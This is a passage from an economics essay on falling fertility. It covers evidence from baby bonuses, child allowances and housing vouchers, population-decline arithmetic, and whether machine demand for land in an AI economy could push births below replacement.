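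Births rose by about 3 per cent after the bonus was introduced. They rose by another 4 per cent in the last months of 2010, after some pregnant women who could still qualify decided against an abortion. Once the bonus had ended, births fell by about 6 per cent, and by much more in the provinces that the crisis had hit hardest. Other spending cuts took effect around the same time, so the end of the bonus may not explain the whole fall.

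The bonus led some Spanish parents only to have children sooner. Women in their early twenties who had a second child had it about two months sooner after the first. But births also rose among women aged 35 to 39, including first births, and many of those children would probably not have been born otherwise. Even if none of the roughly 70,000 additional births would have happened later anyway, each cost the government at least 63,400 euros, about 25 times the bonus.

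Israel changed its monthly child allowance several times as governing coalitions shifted. *Do Financial Incentives Affect Fertility?* (Cohen, Dehejia and Romanov, 2007) tracks married women with at least two children between 1999 and 2005. In 2002, a family with six children could expect 790 shekels a month for a seventh. A reform in June 2003 cut the allowance for any third or later child born from then on to the much lower rate for a first or second child.

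Cohen and colleagues estimate that cutting the allowance for the next child by 150 shekels a month, about 34 dollars, lowered the chance of a pregnancy that year by 7 to 8 per cent. Without the 2003 cut, the women studied would have had 11.8 per cent more babies in 2004. The allowance affected births among secular and ultra-Orthodox Jews and among Arab Muslims, but not among the richest tenth of families. It also affected births among women aged 35 to 45, so the cut probably reduced family size rather than only delaying births.

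### Paid leave in Germany

A flat payment replaces little of the income a surgeon loses by taking a year off to care for a baby. Germany addressed this in January 2007 by replacing a small means-tested benefit with one that pays most mothers 67 per cent of their previous take-home earnings for up to a year, to a maximum of 1,800 euros a month. Some high earners gained as much as 21,000 euros per child, while some of the poorest mothers lost money.

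*Can financial incentives reduce the baby gap?* (Raute, 2018) found that monthly births jumped by almost 4 per cent nine months after the reform. Over the next five years, the chance that a highly educated woman had a baby in a given year rose by up to 23 per cent relative to less educated women. Births also increased among women aged 35 to 44, which suggests that some of the births would not otherwise have happened.

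The 23 per cent figure measures the change in births to highly educated women relative to less educated women. If less educated women had fewer children because they had lost benefits, births to highly educated women rose by less than 23 per cent. Raute's result still supports the view, central to Claudia Goldin's account of low fertility, that lost earnings deter educated women from having children.

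Leave policies have had less consistent effects elsewhere. Raute cites research that found a strong and lasting increase in births after Austria lengthened its paid leave, but little effect from a series of extensions in Norway on completed fertility, the number of children women end up having. In Hannusch and Yum's models, fitted to Germany and Spain, cash child benefits raise births in the short run but have a smaller effect on completed fertility.

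Some changes to working life might raise fertility as much as cash payments do. Many Spanish employers put a long break in the middle of the working day, which keeps parents away from home until late. In one model that Hannusch and Yum describe, ending this practice raises fertility by about 6 per cent, roughly the size of the fall in births when Spain withdrew its bonus.

### Vouchers for housing in Russia

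Russia's programme was far more generous relative to incomes. From 2007, a family that had a second or later child received a certificate worth about $10,000, or roughly 18 months of average pay. Parents could spend it only on housing, a child's education or the mother's pension, and 88 per cent chose housing. Most regions added their own supplements around 2012.

The government prepared the programme without public debate and announced it in October 2006, so few couples could have planned for it. Births jumped nine months later, in July 2007. *Could a child subsidy increase long-run fertility and stability of families?* (Sorvachev and Yakovlev, 2020) estimates that births rose by 10 per cent in the short run and more than 20 per cent in the long run, at a cost of about 50,000 dollars per extra birth. Their later paper, *Long-Run Fertility and General Equilibrium Effects of a Universal Child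 Voucher Program* (2025), reports that the programme has already raised completed fertility among a large group of women.

The long-run figure is less certain than the short-run one. All of Russia got the federal certificate at the same time, so Sorvachev and Yakovlev have to infer much of its lasting effect by comparing births with earlier trends, in a period when Russians were also getting richer. Regional supplements allow a comparison between regions. A supplement as large as the federal payment raised births by about 7 per cent, although most supplements went only to families with a third child. Russia's fertility rate fell from a peak of nearly 1.8 in 2015 to about 1.4 in 2024, while the programme continued.

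The certificates raised house prices, though builders also put up more homes. According to FREE Policy Briefs, births did not respond in Moscow, rose only slightly in St Petersburg, and rose considerably in the rest of the country. Sorvachev and Yakovlev found the strongest response in regions where homes were in short supply and where the certificate bought the most floor space. The payment was fixed in roubles and had the least effect where housing was most expensive, which suggests that any payment that doesn't rise with the price of land may have the same weakness.

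### What these responses imply about prices

Cohen and colleagues also estimate that births fall by about 0.4 per cent when the full price of a child, including some of the mother's lost earnings, rises by 1 per cent. They cite a French estimate of 0.2 per cent for the same rise, while the simple version of Becker's model implies a fall of 1 per cent.

When births respond weakly to the cost of raising children, government spending raises them less, but any increase in costs caused by AI would also reduce them less. If housing makes up a quarter of the cost of a child and the Israeli figure applies, a 10 per cent rise in housing costs would lower births by only about 1 per cent. The Chinese study of house prices found a larger fall, of about 7 per cent, perhaps because home ownership is often a condition of marriage there.

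### National records

Countries that have spent heavily on families have not returned to replacement. The figures below are rounded.

| Country | Main measures | Fertility rate before or early on | Later high | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Tax breaks, housing grants, loans that shrink with each child | 1.2 (2011) | 1.6 (2021) | 1.4 (2024) |
| Poland | Monthly payment per child from 2016 | 1.3 (2015) | 1.45 (2017) | 1.1 (2024) |
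| Singapore | Cash bonus and matched savings from 2001 | 1.4 (2001) | none | 1.0 (2024) |
| Finland | Long paid leave, cheap nurseries | 1.9 (2010) | none | 1.25 (2024) |
| Sweden | Long paid leave, cheap nurseries | 2.0 (2010) | none | 1.4 (2024) |
| South Korea | Monthly payments for babies, longer leave | 0.72 (2023) | 0.80 (2025) | 0.80 (2025) |

Hungary is the best-known case. Its government estimates that family spending is around 5 per cent of GDP, about twice the OECD average. But Czechia's fertility rate recovered without a comparable campaign, as women had children they had postponed, and it also fell back after 2021, to below 1.4 by 2024. Many women in Hungary were also having children they had put off. The number of weddings in Hungary roughly doubled between 2010 and 2021. Cheap loans for newly married couples may have encouraged some of these weddings, so the rise in marriage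 is partly an effect of the policy and partly a separate trend. Hungary's spending may have kept births higher than they would otherwise have been, but it did not prevent the fall after 2021.

Poland began paying parents about 125 dollars a month for each second and later child in April 2016, and extended the payment to first children in July 2019. The amount was 40 per cent of the net minimum wage, according to *Universal Child Benefit and Child Poverty* (2024). Births rose for about two years and then fell well below their starting level, even though the payments cost more than 1 per cent of GDP a year. The payments may have helped many families, but their effect on births was small or temporary, or other changes outweighed it.

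The Nordic countries were once the main evidence that generous parental leave and nurseries keep births near replacement. Fertility there has dropped steeply since 2010, although governments did not dismantle this support. Such policies may explain why Swedish women have more children than Italian women, but they can't explain the decline within Sweden. For the same reason, Kearney and Levine expect modest cash transfers to have little effect on births. They think births will recover substantially only if parenthood becomes more appealing compared with the rest of adult life.

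South Korea's recovery came after the government increased its support. Since 2024 parents have received 1 million won a month, roughly 700 dollars, during a baby's first year. But births would probably have risen without the payments, because weddings rose by about 15 per cent in 2024 as couples caught up after the pandemic, and there were more women in their early thirties. Nobody has yet separated the effects. South Korea's fertility rate of 0.80 is also still lower than in any year before 2022.

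China's subsidy is too new to evaluate. In July 2025 the government announced payments of 3,600 yuan (about 500 dollars) a year for each child under three. A couple who decided to have a baby because of the announcement could hardly have had it before the spring of 2026, so the 17 per cent fall in births in 2025 is almost no evidence of whether the subsidy works. The payment is less than a tenth of average disposable income per person, and Spain's experience suggests it would raise births by a few per cent at most. The demographer Wang Feng, in a Financial Times article quoted by Sumner, argues that officials who once used administrative power to stop couples having large families will find it harder to do the reverse.

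Dutta-Gupta's *Freedom to Raise Children*, published in November 2026 by the American think tank Roosevelt Institute, notes that American women have somewhat fewer children than they want. It argues that governments should help close that gap through childcare, paid leave, secure jobs and affordable housing, without trying to change what women want. Dutta-Gupta expects this to be both the most effective and the most ethical response to falling births. The gap is modest, though, so closing it might not bring births back to replacement level.

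### Romania's ban on abortion

In October 1966, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania tried to force births up by banning most abortions, then the country's main method of birth control, and making contraceptives very hard to get. The total fertility rate rose from 1.9 in 1966 to 3.7 in 1967, a far larger increase than any payment has produced.

Women got illegal abortions or found ways to avoid pregnancy, and within about four years the fertility rate had lost more than half of its increase. By the early 1980s it was back near 2, although the ban was still in force. Officials later tightened the ban, with compulsory gynaecological examinations at some workplaces.

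Around 10,000 women are thought to have died from unsafe abortions before Romania's abortion ban ended in December 1989. The country's maternal death rate was by then the highest in Europe, and it halved in the first year after abortion became legal. Parents who could not or did not want to raise their children had also left many of them in state institutions, which held more than 100,000 children by 1989. Many of the children in these institutions were badly neglected. The ban raised the number of births for some years by taking away people's control over whether to have children, and most of them regained some of that control at great risk.

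### What it would cost to return to replacement

We can estimate how large payments would have to be by applying the constant-elasticity formula for housing costs to the full price of a child. To raise the American fertility rate from 1.57 to 2.1, the government would have to pay about half of that price if the elasticity is −0.42, as in Israel, or about three quarters if it is −0.2, as in France.

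Suppose raising a child costs six years of GDP per person, counting lost earnings. At replacement fertility, the United States would have about 1.4 births a year for every 100 people. Covering half the cost of each child, or three years of GDP per person, would therefore take 3 × 1.4, or about 4 per cent of GDP a year. Covering three quarters would take about 6 per cent. Many rich countries spend more than that on pensions. But the calculation assumes that parents respond to very large payments in the same proportion as to small ones. Hungary's record gives reason to doubt this, since its family spending is already in this range.

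AI could make it easier for governments to subsidise the cost of raising children. If it raised output tenfold and the real cost of raising a child stayed the same, halving that cost for parents would take less than half a per cent of GDP, down from 4 per cent. But land and human care might become more expensive as the economy grew. If the cost of raising a child rose as fast as output, the subsidy would still take 4 per cent of GDP, and a government would have to collect that from whoever received the income.

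A tax on land rent would be a natural way to fund support for families. Owners can't move land abroad or produce less of it, so the tax would not leave families with less land to live on. If land rent is 5 per cent of GDP, a 50 per cent tax on it would raise 2.5 per cent of GDP, about what rich countries now spend on family benefits. The revenue would also grow if land became scarcer, when families would need more help. Taxes on AI output or on the profits of AI companies could raise more, because most of the economy's income might come from machines. But companies could move data centres or report their profits in other countries.

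Families who own homes would pay the land tax too, which was one of Duvenaud's worries, but a payment for each child could more than offset it. If there were one child for every two households, a land tax averaging 5,000 dollars a year per household would fund 10,000 dollars a year per child. On an average plot, a couple with two children would be 15,000 dollars a year better off, and a childless household would be 5,000 worse off.

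### How much of the money would go on rent

If the payments push up rents, landlords get part of the money. How large a part depends on whether builders can respond. Suppose families spend a fixed share of their income on housing and are the only people who want it. If builders add η per cent more space when rents rise by 1 per cent, then

new rent ÷ old rent = (new income ÷ old income)^(1/(1+η))

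The table shows what happens when a child payment raises the income of all families by 10 per cent.

| Response of builders (η) | Rise in rents | Extra space for families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no new homes) | 10% | none |
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 7.4% |

In the first row, families who spend 30 per cent of their income on housing pass 30 per cent of the payment to their landlords, get no extra living space, and keep the rest of the money for food, clothes or childcare. Landlords could get more from a voucher that families can spend only on housing. In practice, parents would gain some space at the expense of people without children, because only parents would receive the payment.

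In an AI economy, if companies could use the land families want for data centres or solar panels, their demand would largely set its price. Families would be a small part of the market, so payments to them would hardly raise the price of land. The payments would help families outbid companies, but they would have to be very large because the price would already be high.

Planning rules could recreate the situation in the first row of the table. If a government reserved a fixed area for homes, that land could not be used for machines and would be cheaper for families than land outside. But families would compete with each other for a limited number of homes, so part of any payment to all of them would go to the owners of the reserved land. The government would also need to let builders put more family-sized homes there, or tax the rent and give the revenue to parents.

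### Whether the state would keep paying

Governments have usually had a financial reason to want more children. Milligan notes that public pensions depend on each generation of workers to support the last, so shrinking generations strain them. If taxes on machines paid for pensions, that strain would disappear. Children would then be only a cost to the treasury, as Wiblin feared, and the general worry about states that no longer need their citizens would apply especially to pronatalist spending.

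However, money has never been governments' only motive for encouraging births. When Quebec introduced its bonus, the finance minister called falling birth rates "a sign of a people in decline". A nation that wants its language or religion to survive would still want children in an automated economy. Parents and would-be parents would also still vote, though voting would protect them only as far as people keep their political power.

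Couples also have good reason to doubt that transfers will last. Quebec cancelled its bonus after nine years and Spain after three and a half, while Israel's allowance rose and fell as its governing coalitions changed. Because of such doubts, a monthly payment could raise births by less than its official value suggests.

Earnings-related leave, which worked well among educated German women, would do little in an economy without jobs because there would be no wages to replace. Governments would have to rely more on cash, housing or assets. Families given a home or shares outright at a child's birth would depend less on later governments, although those governments could still tax the assets.

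## How fast humanity would shrink and whether the decline would correct itself

If births stayed low everywhere, humanity could fall from billions to less than a million within a few centuries. Starting from 8 billion people, with generations 30 years apart, the generation rule (last generation × total fertility rate ÷ 2.1) gives

years to reach a given size = 30 × ln(8 billion ÷ that size) ÷ ln(2.1 ÷ total fertility rate)

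where ln is the natural logarithm. At 1.05 children per woman, each generation is half the size of the one before, and thirteen halvings bring 8 billion people to just under a million.

| Total fertility rate | Next generation as a share of the last | Years to 1 billion people | Years to 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 405 | 1,750 |
| 1.4 | 67% | 155 | 665 |
| 1.05 | 50% | 90 | 390 |
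| 0.7 | 33% | 57 | 245 |

The world's fertility rate is still about 2.2 children per woman, so it would have to fall further to match even the top row. To match the bottom row, it would have to drop slightly below South Korea's record low of 0.72 and stay there for eight generations.

### Momentum and longer lives

The decline would start later than this arithmetic implies. As Fernández-Villaverde explained in his interview with Thompson, a couple with one child are not replacing themselves, but the birth still adds a person to the population while the child's four grandparents are alive. The population starts to fall only when the large older generations die. He expects world population to peak around 2055. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, he and Norrick put the peak at about 9 billion, whereas the UN's central projection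 reaches 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller projection, which follows the UN's central path until 2100 and then moves every country gradually towards the same fertility rate. If that rate is 1.2, roughly East Asia's level, the population drops below 1 billion in 2340. The simple formula gives about 2140 because it leaves out the late start of the decline. Once the decline is under way, the two methods nearly agree on its speed. The population takes 40 years to halve from 1 billion to 500 million in the projection, and 37 years under the formula.

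*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) projects a world population of 10 million in 2549 and 1 million in 2700 if fertility settles at 1.35 children per woman. The dates are nearly the same if the calculation starts from the UN's projected population peak instead of from today.

Longer lives would not change much. Spears and colleagues already assume that life expectancy rises to 100, and raising it to 120 makes little difference, because most of the extra years come after people have finished having children. If everyone lived 20 years longer, the population would reach any given size about 20 years later and then keep shrinking at the same pace. Only an end to ageing, or many more fertile years, would change the outcome.

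A later return to replacement fertility would leave the population permanently smaller, because replacement fertility stops the decline but doesn't reverse it. In the projection by Spears and colleagues, if fertility first settles at 1.66 and then returns to replacement, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7 per cent smaller, and a 30-year delay makes it 19 per cent smaller.

### Whether cheaper land would bring births back

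A shrinking population leaves more land for each person, which in an ordinary economy should make homes cheaper. Suppose that families are the only users of land and spend a fixed share of their income on housing. When the population halves, housing costs then halve relative to incomes. If births respond with a constant price elasticity *e*, the decline stops when

final population ÷ starting population = (2.1 ÷ starting fertility rate)^(1/e)

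Starting from 8 billion people and 1.4 children per woman, the population would settle at about 4.5 billion if the elasticity is −0.7, as in the Chinese study of house prices. It would settle at 2.1 billion with an elasticity of −0.3, and at only 140 million with −0.1. The decline always stops in this calculation, but if the response is weak, it stops only after the population has lost most of its size.

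The decline might also fail to correct itself at all. A smaller population would make land cheaper, but not building materials or labour. If housing is 30 per cent of the cost of raising a child, even free housing would raise fertility only from 1.4 to 2.0 children per woman in Becker's model, still below replacement.

Demand from machines would weaken the correction much further. Total land rent equals what families and machine owners together spend on land. Suppose machine owners spend nine times as much on it as families do. If the number of families halved, total spending would fall by 5 per cent, so land would get only 5 per cent cheaper. Machine owners would cancel that fall within a generation if they increased their spending by 0.2 per cent a year. In Korinek's model of two competing populations, machines similarly multiply to fill whatever room people leave.

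Reserving a fixed area of land for homes would restore the link between population and land prices, but only as long as governments kept the reserve even though machine owners offered far more for the land.

Cheap homes in Japan's shrinking regions have not brought the country's fertility anywhere near replacement, though this is only a partial test of whether cheaper housing raises fertility. In Works in Progress' *The economics of the baby bust with Jesús Fernández-Villaverde*, Fernández-Villaverde points out that when Japan loses 10 per cent of its people, Tokyo may still grow while other towns lose 30 or 40 per cent. The high school and hospital in those towns then close, and perhaps some supermarkets do too. Some rural houses cost almost nothing, but a young couple who bought one might have no job, doctor or school nearby.

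This is weak evidence about what would happen if homes were cheap where people want to live, but it does show that depopulation can make raising children harder in some ways even as it makes houses cheaper. AI could help with remote tutors, robot doctors and driverless deliveries, but a child in an emptying village would still have few other children to play with.

National records also show little sign of a correction. Spears and colleagues count 27 countries where completed fertility has fallen below 1.9 among women born since 1950, and it has not risen back to 2 in any of them. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, conclude that low fertility will probably last. But few of the 27 countries have lost many people yet, so their records are little guide to how births would respond if half the population were gone.

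Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". A bread shortage raises the price of bread, so bakers earn more and bake more, but parents aren't rewarded in the same way when children are scarce, because the future employers and taxpayers who would benefit from a child don't pay for its upbringing. Cheaper land is one of the few market signals that would reach young couples directly, and machines could stop land from getting cheaper.

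### Selection for large families

The decline might instead end because people who have many children make up a growing share of humanity. Imagine ten women, five with one child each and five with three. They average two children, but 15 of the 20 children grow up in three-child families, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children. If 30 per cent of that 0.5 difference carries over into how many children the next generation has, it will average 2.15.

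*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) adds this effect to the UN's projections. Studies of twins and families in countries with low birth rates attribute roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in family size to genes, and Collins and Page used 30 per cent. With the spread of family sizes they assume, the average child always comes from a family one child larger than the average woman's. Because 30 per cent of that difference is inherited in their model, fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation once a country has completed its transition to small families.

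By the end of the century, this raises the world's fertility rate to 2.21 instead of 1.82, and Europe's to 2.46 instead of 1.83. World population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, and is still growing.

Fertility has fallen since then. Sweden's rate dropped by about 0.6 children per woman between 2010 and 2024, as much as selection in this model would add in 60 years. Twin studies measure how much genes explain differences in fertility between people living in similar conditions, so their results don't limit how much a change in conditions could shift everyone's fertility. Collins and Page accept that culture could make fertility rise faster or more slowly than they project.

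Arenberg and co-authors argued in 2022 that children inheriting their parents' tendency toward larger families is not enough to guarantee long-run population growth, partly because birth rates are falling even in the groups where they are highest. Spears and colleagues cite that team's analysis of household surveys from many countries, which found a decline in essentially every population and subgroup, including sixteen subgroups within India. If the most fertile group on Earth eventually averages 1.9 children per woman, the population will shrink even if those children go on to have as many children as their parents did.

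The other reason is that children leave. A high-fertility group grows by its own births only if

(children per woman ÷ 2.1) × share of children who stay > 1

To avoid shrinking, a group averaging 2.5 children must keep at least 84 per cent of them in the group, while a group averaging six needs to keep only 35 per cent. The overall population could still shrink even if children resembled their parents in every group. Spears and colleagues also cite research by Tom Vogl, which found that the actual resemblance is too weak to raise overall fertility by much.

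A Collins and Page co-author replied to such doubts in a comment under Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, arguing that selection accumulates, so anyone who expects a lasting decline has to explain how culture keeps offsetting it. The challenge is fair, but culture has changed in every recent generation. If it stopped changing once fertility had fallen to 1.05, selection adding 0.3 children per generation would raise fertility above replacement in about 120 years, and the population would bottom out at just under 2 billion.

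### The Amish, the Haredim and the price of land

The economist Robin Hanson puts less weight on genes and more on isolation. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that a group must be both fertile and insular to keep growing, because otherwise too many of its young people join the surrounding culture. His main example is the Amish, Christian communities in North America that restrict modern technology. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, the Amish had more than six children per family, and although many people left, their number rose from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, doubling every 16 years.

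One reader of Overcoming Bias put the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) at fewer than 3 million together, and calculated that doubling every 20 years would bring them to about 100 million in a century, too few to replace everyone else. That conclusion depends on everyone else remaining numerous. The table is based on the assumption that the rest of humanity averages 1.05 children per woman and so halves every 30 years.

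| Years from now | Insular groups | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 million | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 60 | 24 million | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| 120 | 190 million | 500 million | 690 million |
| 180 | 1.5 billion | 125 million | 1.7 billion |
| 240 | 12 billion | 31 million | 12 billion |

The total stops falling after about 130 years and exceeds its starting level by year 240. On these assumptions, low fertility would lead to a humanity descended largely from a few religious communities, not to extinction. But few groups have ever kept up such growth for two centuries, and this one probably couldn't, because the twelve billion people in the last row could not all live as Amish farmers do. A reader of Hanson's blog objected that such groups would run out of affordable living space, or move to cities and pick up the habits of the people there.

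Hanson's forecast also assumes that innovation nearly stops as the population falls. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that such groups will lose much less by rejecting technology in a stagnant, shrinking economy. He makes an exception if "full AGI" (AI that can do everything people can) arrives first, or if people stop ageing. In an AI economy, productivity would keep rising even as the human population fell, and a community that refused machines would fall further behind its neighbours every year.

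If the Amish population doubled every 20 years, it would need eight times as much farmland after 60 years. Amish families would have to buy that land from their neighbours and pay for it by selling crops and furniture in competition with robots. Families who already own land could become wealthy as its price rose, but they would gain little if the farms they wanted for their children had become just as expensive.

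The Haredim have one advantage, since most of them already raise large families in cities and need no farmland. But Cohen and colleagues found that even Haredim in Israel had fewer children when the government cut child allowances. Any legal limit on family size under a universal basic income would also affect such communities most.

Selection therefore gives more reason to doubt that humanity would disappear in an ordinary economy than in one where people need ever more money to keep land.

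### Low births that cause lower births

Other feedback could deepen the decline. Spears and colleagues cite Wolfgang Lutz's idea of a "low fertility trap", in which a society gets used to small families. Children with one sibling or none come to see that as normal. Landlords, restaurants and employers then cater less for parents, which makes having children harder for the few who still want them. The lack of recovery in 27 countries is consistent with such a trap, but it could also occur if the original causes of low fertility persisted.

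Voters' interests would change too. Spears and colleagues project that if world fertility settled at 1.2 and people lived to 100, there would eventually be three people over 65 for every two of working age. Japan had about one for every two in 2019. People over 65 would then make up about 60 per cent of adults and could outvote everyone young enough to have a child.

Older voters are more likely to own homes and to depend on their value. When a falling population threatens that value, they have reason to oppose new building, which keeps young couples from getting much of the benefit of having fewer rivals for housing. In an AI economy, older owners could also gain by letting machine companies buy land for housing, because that would keep its price up. A reserve of land for families would reduce the value of their savings, though many older people would still vote for it because they want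 grandchildren or care about other people's children.

Higher taxes to pay for pensions could also leave young couples with less to spend on children, though taxes on machines would relieve that pressure in an AI economy.

Politics could also raise birth rates. A commenter on Overcoming Bias describes Esping-Andersen and Billari's hypothesis that politicians will eventually raise fertility because people in rich countries say they want more than 2.1 children on average but have fewer, so parties could win votes by helping them. More governments have adopted such policies, as the hypothesis predicts, but none of these policies has brought fertility back to replacement. The hypothesis also requires enough voters who are young or care about the young, and the number of young voters falls as generations shrink.

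### Whether AI would leave births time to matter

The strongest objection to this route is that births change a population over generations, while AI could change the economy within years. A child not born in 2030 would have turned 18 in 2048. Nearly everyone who will vote, work or serve in an army before then is already alive. If people lose control of the state in the 2030s or 2040s, falling births will have played almost no part in it.

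Cowen observes that the ratio of AI systems to people is rising rapidly, but falling births would account for little of such a rise. Suppose that the machine economy doubles every five years, in line with Nachtrieb and Smith's faster scenario for electricity, while the human population halves in 30 years. Over those 30 years, the machine economy would grow 64-fold in total and 128-fold per person. With a constant population, it would still grow 64-fold per person.

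If the machine economy doubles only every 23 years, as in their slower scenario, it grows about 2.5-fold in the same period and its size per person grows fivefold, so the fall in population accounts for a large part of the change. Falling births would therefore lead to disempowerment only if AI were powerful enough to outbid families for land but advanced slowly enough to leave the rest of society intact for several generations. Duvenaud's two phases would meet these conditions, but he expects something faster to interrupt them.

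The objection applies mainly to the last step of the argument, that having fewer people would reduce human influence. If people lost their influence early, institutions that no longer needed them could still let land prices rise and births fall. Disempowerment would then cause the population decline instead of resulting from it, but the harm to families would be no smaller.

People might instead secure their position early, with lasting rights to land and a share of what machines earn. Births would then depend on how those rights were written. If people were collectively entitled to a tenth of all land, halving the population would double each person's share, making homes cheaper and allowing the price correction to work. If each person were instead entitled to one acre, the remaining people would have no more land than before, and the rest would become available to machines. A low birth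 rate would then keep reducing humanity's share of the land without anyone breaking the agreement.

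## Whether a decline chosen under high prices is consensual

If a population shrank this way, nobody would have used force or broken an agreement, so some people would call the decline consensual. They could mean any of four things:

- Nobody forced anyone to have fewer children.
- Each couple preferred its choice to the alternatives at the prices it faced.
- People would endorse the overall result if they could choose it together.
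- The people affected had a say in what set the prices.

Suppose 100 couples rent homes in a valley and have one child each. A second child would be worth $15,000 a year to each couple and cost $12,000, including $4,000 for another bedroom, so they all plan to have a second. Then a computing company offers the landlords more for the land, and the cost of a bedroom doubles. A second child would now cost $16,000, and every couple stops at one. Nobody forces them to, and each couple prefers having one child at the new rent.

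But the valley's school needs 150 children to stay open. With only 100 it closes, which is as bad for each couple as losing 3,000 dollars a year. If every couple had had a second child, each would have lost 1,000 dollars a year on that child but kept the school, leaving them 2,000 better off even at the higher rent. No couple could save the school alone, because one more child would not be enough. The couples would therefore reject the overall result, although each chose not to have a second child. They also had no say in the rent, because the landlords live elsewhere and a distant planning office approved the company's plans.

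The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that a choice is still voluntary if the people who narrowed the options acted within their rights. On that view, the couples chose freely if the landlords were entitled to rent to the company. That entitlement depends on property and planning rules, so it matters who wrote them. Young adults already have little influence over such rules. According to Xinhua's *Young people face growing barriers to financial independence, family life* (2026), adults aged 30 and under are 19 per cent of the world's population but hold 2.8 per cent of parliamentary seats. If people lost their influence over the state, as Duvenaud fears, most couples of any age would be in the same position as the valley's tenants.

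### The children people want and the children they have

Surveys give some idea of whether people would endorse the result. The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), which works on reproductive health and rights, surveyed about 14,000 people in 14 countries with the polling company YouGov. UNFPA (2025) reported that one in five people expect not to have the number of children they want. *The "real fertility crisis"?* (Nater, 2025), a blog post for the American campaign group Population Connection, gives the full breakdown.

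| Number of children compared with the ideal | Adults of reproductive age (expected) | People aged 50 and over (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 37% | 38% |
| Fewer | 11% | 31% |
| More | 7% | 12% |
| Did not know or say | 45% | 19% |

The "one in five" figure seems to combine people who expect to have fewer children than they want with people who expect to have more. Only 11 per cent of younger adults expect to have fewer than they want, but 31 per cent of older people had fewer than they wanted. Younger adults may be too optimistic, and nearly half of them gave no answer.

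Two was the most common ideal in every country. If every woman who named a number had that many children, the average would be about 2.15, counting "four or more" as four. That would keep the population roughly stable across these 14 countries, which include both Nigeria and South Korea. Nater argues that if two is the preferred number, a world fertility rate of 2.2 must reflect more unintended births than wanted births that didn't happen. But the average ideal is higher than the most common one, and very close to 2.2.

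Among people who had or wanted children, 39 per cent named financial limits as a reason for having fewer than they wanted, 21 per cent named job insecurity and 19 per cent named housing. In South Korea, 58 per cent named financial limits and 21 per cent named housing, the highest share for housing in any country surveyed. That is a modest share for the cost that AI seems most likely to raise, although people with high rents may also have answered "financial limits".

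UNFPA's *Young adults want relationships, children and hopeful futures* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a larger survey, in which 72 per cent of 108,926 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories rated economic and housing constraints as an important barrier to having children. Respondents to the 2025 survey said which factors had reduced or would reduce their own family size, whereas respondents to this one rated how important each barrier was. Someone can rate a barrier as important even if it doesn't change what they do. The respondents were all internet users, and UNFPA warns that they don't represent any country's population.

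In the same survey, 91 per cent wanted at least one child, and about a quarter of those aged 35 to 39 had fewer than they wanted, according to Xinhua. Money explains only part of the shortfall. Xinhua's *Young people willing to marry and have children if affordable* (2026) reports that the lack of a suitable partner and health problems were the next most important barriers. Stable employment was important to 87 per cent for feeling ready to be a parent. An AI economy might offer few people stable jobs, even if it paid them well.

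### What stated ideals leave out

People can name an ideal number of children without having to pay for them. Most people could also describe an ideal house, but few would say that living in a smaller one violated their consent. When a couple say they can't afford a child, they may lack the money or they may prefer to spend it on something else. They may also find that answer easier to give an interviewer than saying they didn't want one.

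People without children often say they don't want any. The Pew Research Center asked American adults without children how much each of ten possible reasons mattered. In *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*, the sociologist Philip Cohen (2026) finds that personal preference dominates the answers: people don't like children, don't want any, or want other things more. This is compatible with UNFPA's results, because UNFPA asked its questions about money only of people who had or wanted children.

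Ranking children against other goals better shows what people would give up for them. For *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026) surveyed 7,975 Americans aged 25 to 45 and showed them descriptions of lives that varied at random in five respects: relationship, children, career, finances and home ownership. Respondents aged 25 to 34 who had never married and had no children thought that each of the other four added much more to life satisfaction than children did. They thought children would make life worse for someone without a fulfilling relationship.

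Many of these people might still say they would like two children. But if they put a home first, an expensive one could use up the money and years they might have spent on a child.

Parents who had been married rated children as a benefit. Kearney and colleagues note that this may be because people who value children are more likely to have them, or because having children changes what people value. If parenthood changes people's values, a couple without children can't fully know what they are giving up, and parents can't easily judge what their lives would have been like without children.

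The number of children people consider ideal can also adapt to prices. The average ideal has already fallen slightly in the surveys that Fernández and colleagues compared. If it fell to 1.4 over several generations of expensive housing, the gap between desired and actual family size would disappear in many countries without any rise in births. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of consent where prices have been high for a long time.

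### The economist's usual reply

Many economists would say the valley's couples have suffered a pecuniary externality, an effect of other people's choices that works only through market prices. Factory smoke harms neighbours directly and uses up something valuable, clean air, whereas a higher rent moves money from tenants to landlords.

If we ignore the school for now, each couple loses the 3,000 dollars a year they expected to gain from a second child, which was worth 15,000 to them and cost 12,000 before the company arrived. But the landlord now gets 8,000 instead of 4,000 for the bedroom they would have rented. The room has gone to the user who values it more, so the landlord could pay the couple 3,000 in compensation and still be 1,000 better off.

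In complete competitive markets, no rearrangement could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. "Competitive" means that no buyer or seller is large enough to set prices. "Complete" means that people can trade everything they care about, including goods for future delivery and insurance against every risk.

This result doesn't imply that the outcome is fair. The landlord could compensate the couple but has no obligation to, and an outcome can be efficient even if a few people own all the land. Economists who accept the argument can still favour taxing the landlord and giving the money to tenants.

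The argument can fail in the case of the school, because each second child would help keep it open for other families and nobody pays the parents for this benefit. Each couple loses the 3,000 they would have gained from the child and another 3,000 from the school's closure. This total of 6,000 is more than the landlord's extra 4,000.

### Trades that nobody can make

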